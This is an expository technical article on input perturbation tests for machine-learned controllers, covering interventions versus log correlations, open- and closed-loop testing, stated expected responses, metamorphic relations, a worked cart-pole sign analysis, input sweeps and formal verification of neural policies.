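# Input perturbation tests: checking whether a learned controller responds to the right physical variables

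## Learned controllers and the question the test asks

An input perturbation test examines a controller produced by machine learning. The tester deliberately changes one or more of the controller's inputs, records how its output changes, and compares that change with the one expected from physics and engineering practice. The test is needed because a learned controller has no design document. An engineer who writes a control law chooses which measurements enter it and with what sign, whereas a training algorithm adjusts thousands of numerical weights until a score improves, without anyone choosing what the finished network relies on.

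Such controllers have begun to run real plants. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by a reward) now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa reported early reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use, but these are its own figures, and it was still evaluating the system in detail. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that engineers at an ENEOS Materials plant checked the trained controller's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. Input perturbation tests provide a set procedure for this kind of check.

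### The policy and its inputs

The trained part of a controller is its policy, the function that maps the current inputs, and any memory the controller keeps, to an action. It is usually written a = π(s), where s is the inputs and a is the action, as in the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). In a stochastic policy, π gives a probability for each action, and the controller draws one action according to those probabilities.

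In a factory, for example, machines draw compressed air from a tank, a compressor refills it, and the pressure has to stay within a band. The controller's inputs might be a pressure reading, a forecast of demand for the next few seconds and the compressor's present load. Its action is the compressor's next load. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained policies of this kind for a tool factory.

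Two common ways to obtain the policy π are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy runs a simulated tank many thousands of times, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward. The reward might subtract the cost of electricity and a penalty for excess pressure. Imitation learning uses a log of what an existing controller or a skilled operator did, and training adjusts the weights until the policy's actions match the log. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised learning in which each recorded state is an example and the expert's action is its label.

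An input channel, meaning one number fed to the policy, differs from the physical variable it is meant to report. For example, a policy receives a tank's pressure as a gauge reading, which can drift, lag or fail. Sometimes no single channel corresponds to the variable. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory heating network with a heat store. Control depends on how much heat the store holds, but the policy receives three temperatures, from the bottom, middle and top. Because the water lies in layers of different temperature, three sensors are too few to determine the stored heat accurately. A tester can change any of the three readings, but no single reading represents the stored heat.

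### What a good score leaves open

A policy's score depends only on the actions it took in the states it encountered. Suppose the air tank has two gauges that agreed throughout training. A policy that uses the left gauge, one that uses the right gauge and one that averages them can all take the same actions and earn the same reward. Their actions start to differ when one gauge drifts.

The heating network illustrates how little we can conclude from performance scores. Over 90 simulated days, the learned policy cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller, and kept slightly closer to the target temperature. Over three days on the real plant, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its temperature shortfall was 3.5 kelvin against 1.1. The real runs were short and began from different conditions, so the cost difference in particular may mean little. Energy prices were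 among the policy's inputs, yet in both settings it did not exploit the price swings. It kept the heat store permanently active, switching often between charging and discharging, and left one of the two combined heat and power units off. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts, the weighting of the reward and too steep a discount on later rewards. They may well be right, but neither the scores nor the observed behaviour can show whether the policy's actions depended on the price channels at all. Testing that requires changing the price while holding every other channel fixed.

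In *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, Jagtap (2026) calls high reward alone "a weak basis for trust" and asks which measurements a policy uses and how. For the tank, this becomes three questions that are easy to confuse.

To check whether the policy's action depends on the pressure reading, one can give it two states that differ only in that reading and see whether the load changes. This tests only a property of the policy as a function, so it requires no knowledge of compressors.

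The test checks whether the action changes in a physically sensible way. With demand unchanged, a higher pressure reading should lower the load or leave it alone. A policy may respond strongly to pressure and still raise the load as pressure rises over part of the range. Recognizing that as an error requires knowledge of how the tank should be operated.

An input perturbation test checks whether a controller's action would still be right if the usual link between its inputs broke. Suppose demand in this factory peaks at eight every weekday morning and the controller also receives the time. A policy that raises the load by the clock will appear to work well until the first public holiday, when the usual peak doesn't occur. The time is a proxy, an input that predicts the right action only because it is correlated with the variable that matters. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot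 Policies* (2026) describes a robot that often pulled a book out horizontally from under another because its demonstrations mostly paired that motion with a white background; it succeeded 44% of the time. Reinforcement learning can produce the same fault. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) points out that a limited training budget can leave a policy giving too much weight to inputs that merely correlate with the state of the task.

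A policy can pass on dependence and direction but still fail on magnitude. For example, the clock-driven policy might also respond to pressure in the right direction, but too weakly to matter when the clock is wrong.

### Observing and intervening

The cheapest way to look for dependence is to search the operating log for inputs that move with the action. The standard measure is the correlation coefficient. For n paired records of an input x and an action y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

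r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

and it runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the points lie on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend. The same formula applied to two inputs shows whether they are correlated inputs, ones whose values move together.

An input can correlate perfectly with a function's output even if the function does not use that input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not use x₂. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. Anyone who observes x₂ = 1 can then predict an output of 1, and the correlation between x₂ and the output is r = 1. If we instead force x₂ to 1 and let x₁ vary as usual, the output averages one half, the same as when we force x₂ to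 0.

The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, expresses this difference. E[Y | X₂ = 1] is the average output over the cases in which x₂ happened to be 1. E[Y | do(X₂ = 1)] is the average after someone sets x₂ to 1 while the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution. In the example, the first is 1 and the second is ½. An input perturbation test is an intervention in this sense. Janzing and colleagues point out that the intervention changes the number that enters the algorithm, not the object in the world. The tester therefore doesn't need a theory of what causes what in the plant, because it is enough that the algorithm's inputs cause its outputs. But forcing the pressure channel to 8 bar shows only what the policy does with a reading of 8 bar, not what the tank would do.

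*Null importance* (2026) defines an input as causally irrelevant if the distribution of outputs stays the same whatever value the input is forced to take. This definition also covers stochastic policies, but it averages over all the other inputs, which can hide dependence. Suppose changing a channel switches the load from low to high in half of all states and from high to low in the other half. The overall distribution of loads may not change, even though the policy depends on the channel in every state. For a controller, it is safer to test for dependence with the other inputs held at stated values.

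In control systems, the log can also hide causal connections. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, showed that these systems produce correlations indistinguishable from zero between variables with a strong causal connection, and very high correlations between variables with no direct one. This happens because a controller holds some variable nearly constant against disturbance, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else.

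Suppose the tank's controller has one input, the pressure reading, and sets the compressor load in proportion to the running total of past pressure shortfalls (engineers call this integral control). Let demand rise and fall in a slow, regular wave. Once the start-up disturbance has died away, the load rises and falls with demand. Since the load is proportional to the running total of shortfalls, the shortfall is largest where the load climbs fastest, midway up the wave, and zero at the crest and the trough. Over whole cycles, the correlation between pressure and load is therefore zero, even though pressure is the controller's only input, while the correlation between demand and load is close to 1. An analyst with only the log would wrongly conclude that the controller responds to demand. Raising the pressure reading by hand for a few seconds would correct the mistake, because the load would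 fall.

### Open loop and closed loop

It matters whether the policy's actions after the intervention affect its later inputs. In an open-loop test, the tester evaluates the policy on given inputs, and its actions have no effect on the inputs that follow. In a closed-loop test, the actions drive the plant, or a simulator of it, and the next inputs come from the result. (Control engineers also use "open-loop" for a controller that gets no feedback, but here it describes the test.) Research on self-driving cars uses both kinds of test. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that an open-loop evaluation replays recorded observations and traffic, while a typical closed-loop one generates the observations in a simulator as the car moves and uses algorithms to control the other vehicles.

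Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ because behaviour cloning minimises error on the states the expert visited. Once the policy runs, its small errors can lead it into other states, where its actions may be much worse. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that open-loop scoring often penalises good alternatives to the recorded path and usually leaves out the reactions of other road users. They also cite earlier work in which driving models did well in open loop by relying heavily on signals about the car's own motion instead of sensor data about the road, the kind of fault an input perturbation test is meant to detect.

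*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found eight driving planners with complete published results on both an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark. Spearman's ρ, the correlation between rankings, was 0.90 for the overall scores, though some planners ranked differently on the two benchmarks. For the open-loop collision measure alone, ρ was only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the measure of progress along the route. Eight planners is a small sample, and a driving score does not measure how an action responds to an input. Still, it would be rash to assume that a response found in open loop carries over unchanged to a running system.

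Open-loop testing makes it easier to find out which inputs a policy uses, because nothing else changes. If the tester adds 0.2 bar to the pressure channel, any change in the load comes from that channel. Bezold and colleagues ran their perturbation test this way. If the tester instead adds the same offset while the integral controller is running a tank with steady demand, the load dips and the real pressure falls until the gauge, still 0.2 bar too high, reads the target value again. The load is then roughly back where it started, but the tank pressure is 0.2 bar below target. Someone who compared only the load before and after would conclude that the pressure reading makes no difference, even though it is the controller's only input. Jagtap gives the same warning about airflow control, where the policy changes the flow that its sensors then measure, so the tester has to design each intervention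 with the feedback in mind.

Closed-loop tests are still useful because a plant operator cares about what happens to the tank. A policy's response to a false reading may look alarming in open loop but do little harm once feedback corrects it, while the effects of a response that looks small may build up over many steps.

### Why surviving a push is a different matter

Engineers were disturbing controllers on purpose long before anyone asked what a neural network relies on. Most of that work is robustness testing, which checks whether a controller keeps working when disturbed. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used a four-legged robot called ANYmal, defines a robust policy as one that prevents falls and collisions of the robot's body under attack. A standard test of this sort pushes the robot with a random force every two seconds and checks whether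 it stays up.

Shi and colleagues searched for the worst case. They trained a second policy to make the robot fail, penalising it for every moment the robot did not. This policy chose disturbances within realistic limits, including errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation. It found a sequence of small disturbances that destabilised a walking policy on flat ground, even though that walking policy had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a demanding contest for robots in underground terrain.

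A push acts on the robot's body, and the sensors then register the effects. An orientation error changes an input directly, as an input perturbation test does, but Shi and colleagues checked only whether the robot failed. An input perturbation test would measure how far and in which direction the commanded joint positions moved when the orientation reading changed, then compare that with a prior statement of how they should move. The simpler of the two policies that Shi and colleagues attacked takes 48 numbers as input: velocity commands, the direction of gravity, the body's velocity, and the positions, velocities and previous targets of the joints. Whether the robot falls or stays upright does not show which of these inputs the policy relied on.

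Counting falls and testing input perturbations can lead to opposite conclusions about a policy. A walking policy should depend on the direction of gravity. If the gravity reading is false, a policy that uses it properly may stumble, while one that never uses it keeps walking undisturbed. The policy that does not use the reading is better if judged by falls, but it would score worse on an input perturbation test because its joint commands should have changed with the reading and did not.

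## Writing down the expected response

Suppose a tester adds 2 metres per second to the speed reading of a motorway driving policy, and the acceleration the policy commands stays the same. One engineer calls this a fault because the car should slow down, while another calls it a welcome tolerance of a bad speedometer. They can't settle the argument from the measurement, because neither stated beforehand how the policy should respond.

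An expected response is a statement, made before the test, of how the action should change, or stay the same, when an input changes. To be usable, it must specify the input channel, the size of the change, the values of the other inputs, the deviation that counts as a failure, and the states in which it applies. For example, a car that is already braking as hard as it can will not brake harder when its speed reading rises, so a tester who didn't exclude such states would wrongly record a fault.

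### Kinds of expectation

Six forms cover most of what an engineer would want to state about a controller. In the table below, f(u) is the action when the channel under test has the value u and every other input stays at its stated value. The policy drives a car on a motorway. Its action is the acceleration in every row except the last, where it is the steering angle.

| Kind | Formula | Example |
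|---|---|---|
| Sign | f(u + δ) < f(u) for a stated step δ > 0 (or > for the opposite sign) | A speed reading 2 m/s higher lowers the acceleration |
| Monotonicity | f(u) ≤ f(w) whenever u < w, within a stated range | A longer gap to the car ahead never lowers the acceleration |
| Threshold | f(u) ≤ −b if u < c, and f(u) > −b if u ≥ c | At gaps shorter than c, the car brakes at rate b or harder; at longer gaps it brakes less hard |
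| Saturation | f(u) and f(w) differ by at most ε for all u, w ≥ c | Beyond 150 m, the length of the gap makes no difference |
| Invariance | f(u) and f(w) differ by at most ε for all u, w in a stated range | Cabin temperature makes no difference |
| Mirror symmetry | π(Ms) = −π(s), where M swaps left and right in every input | Mirroring the road and the car's place on it reverses the steering |

A sign expectation compares only two readings. If the gap grows from 30 to 60 metres and the acceleration rises, the sign is right, but the acceleration may still have dipped between 40 and 50 metres. A monotonicity expectation rules out the dip, but checking it takes many more evaluations. For the air tank, an engineer would expect the load to fall with pressure and rise with demand until the compressor reaches a limit, which combines monotonicity with saturation. For a threshold expectation, the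 tester should leave a band around the threshold c in which either response passes, because a neural network usually gives a steep slope where a hand-written rule would jump.

Mirroring the state changes many inputs together. If a car is centered on a straight road and pointing straight ahead, the state is its own mirror image. The formula then requires π(s) = −π(s), so the steering angle must be zero, which a single evaluation can check. With several outputs, a rule for rearranging them replaces the minus sign; on a four-legged robot, for instance, the left and right legs swap commands. But the plant and the task must also be symmetric. Traffic rules that allow overtaking on only one side break the symmetry, and so does a battery mounted on a robot's left side.

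### Judging an action without knowing the right one

For most controllers, nobody has a list of the correct action for each input, so a test can't simply compare the controller's actions with one. Software engineers call a mechanism for deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle, and the lack of one is the test-oracle problem. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two controllers for an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its lower end. Controller A steadies the rod in 10 seconds on average but overshoots by up to 15 degrees, while controller B takes 15 seconds and overshoots by at most 5. Neither is the only correct controller, so the action one takes in a given state can't serve as the right answer for the other.

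A common workaround is to judge the whole run. According to *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the oracle is then often a function that takes a trajectory and returns pass or fail, for example based on whether the run broke a safety rule. Judging the whole run is a form of robustness testing and has the same limits. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists two other sources of oracles: differential testing, which compares programs meant to do the same job, and metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs.

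Metamorphic testing needs no correct answers. *MetaSpace* (2026) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of some awkward number x, but sin(x) and sin(π − x) must be equal, so any difference between the two outputs reveals an error. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing policies, write the general form for a program P and two inputs x and y as

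rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

If the inputs satisfy the relation rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation rₒ. Every row in the table above has this form except the threshold, which limits the action itself. Whoever writes the threshold must therefore already know how hard a car should brake at a given gap.

Passing a metamorphic test is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as Gross and colleagues stress. For example, a program that returns zero for every x satisfies the sine relation.

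If a policy steers differently on mirrored roads, it must be wrong on at least one of them, but comparing the two responses doesn't show which. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) narrowed this down in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. They extracted simple rules from a trained policy, such as "go north if there is food to the north and no wall", and used symmetries of the game to extend each rule to matching situations. Then they forced the policy to obey the extended rules and measured the reward. If the reward rose, the original rule was probably sound and the policy had failed to learn its counterpart. They found such weaknesses in tests on six versions of Pac-Man and five road-driving tasks.

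Relations can also be wrong. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a plausible transformation can be invalid for inputs that violate an unstated precondition. In an example from Gross and colleagues, a spacecraft landing under stronger gravity should use more thrust. This relation fails if the engine is already at full power. It also assumes that the policy can detect the stronger gravity, either from an input channel or from how fast the craft is falling.

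The choice of tolerance can matter as much as the choice of relation. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, tested five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. They took 1,864 simulated runs that had succeeded and made five altered versions of each, 9,320 in all. Three alterations should have left the arm's path alone: a synonym in the instruction, an extra object 10 centimetres from the target, and a slight change in brightness. The other two should have changed it: an instruction *not* to do the task, and a target moved to a new place. For the moved target, they bounded the change from both sides,

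α‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β‖Δp‖,

where ‖Δp‖ is how far the target moved, d is the distance between the old and new paths, and α and β are constants. An arm that barely reacts breaks the lower bound and one that lurches breaks the upper.

With a tolerance of 0.2 metres, these relations flagged 1,991 runs that the ordinary success check had passed, and missed 1,776 that the success check flagged. Two experts reviewed a sample of the failures and found that those flagged by the relations included needless detours, unsteady motion and collisions, which a check on the object's final position tends to miss.

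The totals deserve less weight. The share of all pairs that violated their relation was 77%, 48% and 25% at tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres. Valle and colleagues had set those tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the path differences in a preliminary analysis. For a relation that forbids change, that choice alone would put about 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs over the tolerance. It would be better to base the tolerance on the task, such as the clearance between the gripper and the nearest obstacle, or on how much the path varies when the tester repeats an unchanged run.

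### How intuition gets the sign wrong

Even the sign of a response can be hard to guess. The cart-pole, a standard exercise in control engineering, is a simple example. A cart runs along a straight track with a pole hinged on top. The controller pushes the cart left or right with a force F to keep the pole upright and the cart at the centre of the track. Suppose the cart is at rest half a metre right of the centre, with the pole exactly upright. Which way should the controller push?

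Most people would say left. To check, let x be the cart's distance to the right of the centre and v its velocity. Let θ be the pole's lean and ω the rate at which the lean changes. A lean to the right counts as positive, as in the cart-pole equations published with the software SharpNEAT, and so does a push to the right. Take a cart of 1 kilogram, a light pole 1 metre long with a 0.1-kilogram weight at its tip, no friction, and gravity rounded to 10 m/s². For small angles, Newton's laws give

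x″ = F − θ
θ″ = 11θ − F,

where two primes mark an acceleration. According to the second equation, gravity tips a leaning pole further over, and a push to the right tips the pole to the left.

The simplest controller that uses all four inputs is linear state feedback, a weighted sum of them:

F = k₁x + k₂v + k₃θ + k₄ω.

The weights k₁ to k₄ are the gains. To find out whether a set of gains works, substitute this force into the two equations and look for motions that grow or shrink as e^(λt). Such motions exist only when

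λ⁴ + (k₄ − k₂)λ³ + (k₃ − k₁ − 11)λ² + 10k₂λ + 10k₁ = 0.

The cart and pole settle at the centre if all four solutions for λ have negative real parts. A designer can choose the solutions and work backwards. Setting all four to −2 makes the polynomial (λ + 2)⁴ = λ⁴ + 8λ³ + 24λ² + 32λ + 16. Matching the coefficients gives k₁ = 1.6, k₂ = 3.2, k₃ = 36.6 and k₄ = 11.2.

With the cart half a metre to the right and everything else at zero, the force is 1.6 × 0.5 = +0.8 newtons, so the controller pushes the cart further right.

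Solving the equations shows why this works. The rightward push lasts only 0.17 seconds, during which the pole begins to tip left. The term 36.6θ then becomes dominant and drives the cart left to catch the pole. The cart reaches 0.517 metres after 0.41 seconds, turns round, and is within 2 centimetres of the centre after 4 seconds. Inverted-pendulum notes from MIT compare this to balancing a ruler on your hand, where you move the ruler to the right by first moving your hand sharply to the left. In a laboratory exercise at the University of Utah, students explain a related effect, in which the commanded cart position initially moves opposite to the requested step.

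Every linear controller that stabilises this system has k₁ > 0, wherever the designer put the solutions. The last term of the polynomial, 10k₁, is the product of all four solutions, and four numbers with negative real parts (any complex ones in conjugate pairs) always have a positive product. If k₁ is negative, one solution is a positive real number, and almost any small disturbance grows. Other masses and pole lengths change the factor of 10 but leave it positive. The result also applies to a neural network without memory if its output varies smoothly near the centre, because such a function is nearly linear over small enough distances.

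The same polynomial determines the other signs. The coefficient k₂ must be positive, so a cart moving right also needs a push to the right. As one would guess, the controller must push the cart toward the side the pole leans, and k₃ must exceed 11 + k₁, or the cart cannot get under the falling pole.

Watching a good controller would not have corrected the mistake, just as the air tank's log did not. Between 0.17 and 1.4 seconds, the cart is right of centre and the force pushes it left, because the pole is leaning left.

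The expected response also depends on the task. A policy rewarded only for keeping the pole up for a few seconds does not need to return the cart to the centre, so it might reasonably give x almost no weight.

### Reference controllers and plant models

For these reasons, expectations should come from a reference controller of known design or from the equations of the plant. The tester feeds the reference and the learned policy the same pairs of states and compares how their actions change. Standard methods exist for designing a cart-pole reference. Cal Poly Pomona's *State-Space Model and LQR Example* uses one of them, the linear quadratic regulator, which picks the gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. The sign of a gain is easy to misread, because many texts, including one by Zhang and colleagues, write the feedback as U = −KX. Under that convention,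 a position gain of −1.6 means a push to the right when the cart's position is positive.

Working controllers can have very different gains, so the policy should not have to match the reference's exact numbers. If the designer of the cart-pole controller puts all four solutions at −1 instead of −2, the position gain falls from 1.6 to 0.1 and the angle gain from 36.6 to 17.1. The controller still works but brings the cart back more slowly. A sixteenfold difference in a gain therefore does not indicate a fault, but a change of sign does. A sensible procedure is to design several reference controllers with different priorities and require the policy to match only what they all have in common.

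Jagtap proposes this kind of comparison in his October 2026 review of learned flow control, which focuses on high-speed flows. In these flows, a controller may have to steady a shock, a sudden jump in air pressure that can move back and forth over a wing. He suggests silencing the sensor nearest the shock, shifting the timing of the control action relative to the shock's oscillation, or changing the airspeed slightly. Any of these could show whether the policy tracks the shock or only a signal correlated with it. The results can then be compared with classical controllers whose gains and delays are explicit. He thinks a policy that follows the same logic is more likely to be responding to the real physics, and he regards a difference as "either a discovery or a warning".

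The tester can sometimes use the plant model to decide between the two. In the cart-pole, a negative position gain near the centre is a warning, because the algebra rules it out for any controller that has to bring the cart back. There is no such short proof for an airflow with moving shocks, so the tester has to run both the policy and the reference and see which controls the flow better. This comparison should use a different simulator from the one that trained the policy. Jagtap warns that a learning agent will exploit numerical errors in its simulator, such as a shock that the software smears out. An expected response derived from the same simulator would contain the same errors, so the policy would pass. He recommends repeating the tests on a more accurate simulation and eventually in experiments.

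Zhang and colleagues use known controllers to test the training software instead of a finished policy. They generate random linear systems for which they already have a stabilising controller and an energy-like quantity that it always reduces. They then have the software train its own controller on each system and check whether that controller also reduces the quantity. Averaged over the settings they tried, this test told faulty software from sound software 75.2% of the time, which is useful but far from certain, even though the systems' equations are completely known.

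### Pairing what should change with what should not

A controller that always outputs zero passes several rows of the table. Its output is invariant to every change, saturates, is mirror-symmetric, and never breaks a monotonicity rule. More realistically, a policy that ignores one channel passes every invariance test on that channel, including those meant to show that it isn't fooled by irrelevant changes. So each change that should leave the action unchanged needs to be paired with one that should alter it.

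Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, based a score on this principle. Their policy controls a two-armed robot using three cameras, including one on each wrist, a written instruction and the positions of the arms. They were concerned with three habits a policy can learn from successful demonstrations: reaching for whatever object is prominent in the wrist camera, performing the operation it associates with a noun whatever the verb, and lifting after closing its gripper even if the gripper is empty.

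For each habit they prepared two sorts of edit to the inputs. A null edit should not change the action, for example a decoy object placed off the arm's path or a paraphrase of the instruction. A causal edit should change it by a known amount, for example an instruction that names a different object. The known amount, Δa*, is the difference between two recordings of an expert who started from the same state under the original and the edited condition. Here a human operator serves as the reference controller. The score has two parts:

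R = average of ‖π(edited) − π(original)‖ / ‖a*‖ over the null edits
S = average of ⟨π(edited) − π(original), Δa*⟩ / ‖Δa*‖² over the causal edits

In R, a* is the reference action for the unedited input, so R measures how far the policy moves when it should not. The angle brackets in S denote the inner product, which picks out the part of the policy's change that points in the required direction. S is 1 if the policy makes exactly the required change and 0 if it does not react. After limiting both to the range from 0 to 1, Liu and colleagues combine them as

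GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

The score is the harmonic mean of S and 1 − R, so it is high only if both are high. With S = 0.6 and R = 0.2, it is 0.69. A policy that ignores the input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. The calculation needs only open-loop evaluations, which were run on 100 recorded observations.

PerturBot changes the training data to break the three habits. It adds decoys to the wrist-camera images, makes the instructions more detailed, and includes recordings of random and failed movements labelled with what they actually show. Liu and colleagues tested it on a real robot against ordinary training from the same starting model and against a policy without wrist cameras. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 50 trials.

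| Policy | Picked the distractor | Picked the instructed object | Lifted after an empty grasp | Lifted a secured object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68 | 88 | 82 | 94 |
| No wrist cameras | 12 | 48 | 88 | 90 |
| PerturBot | 20 | 90 | 24 | 92 |

The policy without wrist cameras found the right object only about half the time because it could not see objects up close. It avoided distractors for the same reason, so the distractor test alone would rank it best of the three. PerturBot cut distractor errors from 68% to 20% and lifts after an empty grasp from 82% to 24%, while its responses to the variables that should affect its behavior changed little.

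Collecting more demonstrations had a much smaller effect. Under ordinary training, increasing the number from 125 to 1,000 raised task success from 30% to 48%, but raised the average score only from 0.21 to 0.25.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failures by ranking 36 trained policies by it and comparing that order with their failure rates in trials on the robot. The score's rank correlation with avoiding failure was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.86. The correlation was 0.44 for 1 − R alone, which rewards not moving and ranked the policy without wrist cameras above ordinary training. It was 0.38 for S alone and 0.31 for task success, whose interval includes zero. The intervals are wide, but those for the differences between the combined score and each part exclude zero, though only narrowly for 1 − R (a difference of 0.28, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.52).

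That is good but limited evidence for pairing. The 36 policies came from twelve training recipes with three random seeds each, all built on one model and tested on one kind of task. The failures were also of the same types that the edits imitate, so the 0.72 may not carry over to types the edits don't cover. Another limitation is that S cannot exceed 1, so a response three times too large gets the same S as an exact one. That may not matter much when the question is which object to grasp, but it could hide a serious fault in a controller that sets a valve or a compressor load.

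## Sweeping one input while holding the others fixed

In a sweep, the tester evaluates the policy repeatedly, moving one input through a range while holding the others at set values. Plotting the action against that input shows whether the action dips, jumps or levels off between two readings. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that statisticians draw the same curve for prediction models and call it a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") plot.

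### Running the sweep

In the air tank example with one variable-speed compressor, at a given pressure, a higher demand forecast should never lower the load.

The tester first chooses the input channel, its range and the spacing of the test values. For the forecast, the range might run from zero to somewhat more than the compressor can deliver, because the load should level off at the compressor's limit. About a hundred evenly spaced values would be a reasonable start. Neural networks usually receive scaled numbers instead of cubic metres per second, so the tester must apply the same scaling as the running controller.

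The next step is to fix the other inputs, here the pressure and the present load. The tester can copy them from a recorded moment or choose them by hand, which also allows settings that the log lacks, such as an emergency. The tester usually needs to repeat the sweep at several settings. Averaging the results can hide opposite responses, so *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposes plotting a separate curve for each observation.

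The tester then evaluates the policy at every value with any randomness switched off, since random actions would scatter the points around the curve. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that learned controllers for computer networks mostly run without randomness once deployed, taking the most probable action instead of drawing one. If the action is continuous, the tester can plot the mean of the distribution. A policy with memory must start each evaluation from the same memory, or the curve will depend on the order of the test values.

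Finally, the tester plots the curves and compares them with the expected response. A plot is good for noticing surprises, but the verdict should come from a number. For test values u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ and a load f that should never fall, a suitable number is

D = the maximum of f(uᵢ) − f(uⱼ) over all i < j,

the largest fall from any tested value to any later one. The policy passes if D stays within a tolerance that the tester set beforehand. Comparing only neighbouring values would be a mistake. A load that slips by 0.01 at each of 20 steps never breaks a tolerance of 0.02 per step, yet it falls by 0.2 in all.

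### What the grid can miss

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute r(z) = max(0, z). Four of them are enough to build a policy with a fault that a sweep can miss. Let u be the forecast as a fraction of the compressor's capacity, and let the load be

f(u) = r(u) − 10·[r(u − 0.42) − 2r(u − 0.45) + r(u − 0.48)].

The load equals the forecast except for forecasts between 0.42 and 0.48, where it drops to 0.15 and recovers. A sweep in steps of 0.1 misses this dip and produces a straight line, because the load still equals the forecast at 0.4 and 0.5.

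The steeper the policy can get, the finer the grid has to be. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the test values are h apart, the curve can dip below the lower of two neighbouring results by at most Lh/2. The steepest slope in the example is 11, so a spacing of 0.1 could hide a dip of up to 0.55. To rule out hidden dips deeper than 0.05, the spacing must be about 0.009 or less. Software can compute an upper limit on L for a trained network, but Zangooei and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't help much if the policy scores a list of actions and picks the one with the best score, since a tiny change in the scores can change which action it picks.

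ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype neural networks advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) varied the distance to an intruder approaching head-on. Over one stretch of distances, sampling showed only "weak left", but an exact calculation revealed a zone of "strong left" inside it. By combining many such calculations, they also found a region behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could trigger a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

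The exact method works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along the sweep, each output changes linearly until some unit switches between zero and a positive value. The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and finds every point where a unit switches. In the four-unit example, these points are 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, so evaluating the network there and at the two ends of the sweep gives the complete curve. The method often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, so there is little reason to use a grid instead when the policy is this kind of network.

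### Proving a property over a region

Even an exact curve applies only to one setting of the other inputs. With eight other inputs and ten values for each, there would be 100 million curves to draw, and gaps would remain between them. Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) defines the task for a single decision as finding out whether

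there is an x in X such that f(x) is in Y,

where X is the region of inputs, f is the policy and Y is the set of forbidden outputs. A solver either proves that no such x exists or returns one as a counterexample. It may also run out of time.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 ACAS Xu networks of 300 ReLUs each. They noted that the usual picture of the networks' advice came from a finite set of samples and could miss wrong advice between them. They proved that one network always advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another network should have reported no conflict or continued with "weak left" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left", but they found a case where it did neither. Simulations had already suggested this fault.

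Such proofs can take a long time. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so in practice every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Checking one of their properties took an average of 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and the solver did not finish on the other four.

Most expected responses compare two actions, so the solver has to handle two copies of the policy, one of which receives the shifted input. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks. Zangooei and colleagues have now done it for three controllers of realistic size. Their condition for an action that should rise with an input, or stay the same, is

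π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d

for every x in the region and every shift s that raises the chosen input by at most ε and leaves the rest alone. The tolerance d allows for small falls.

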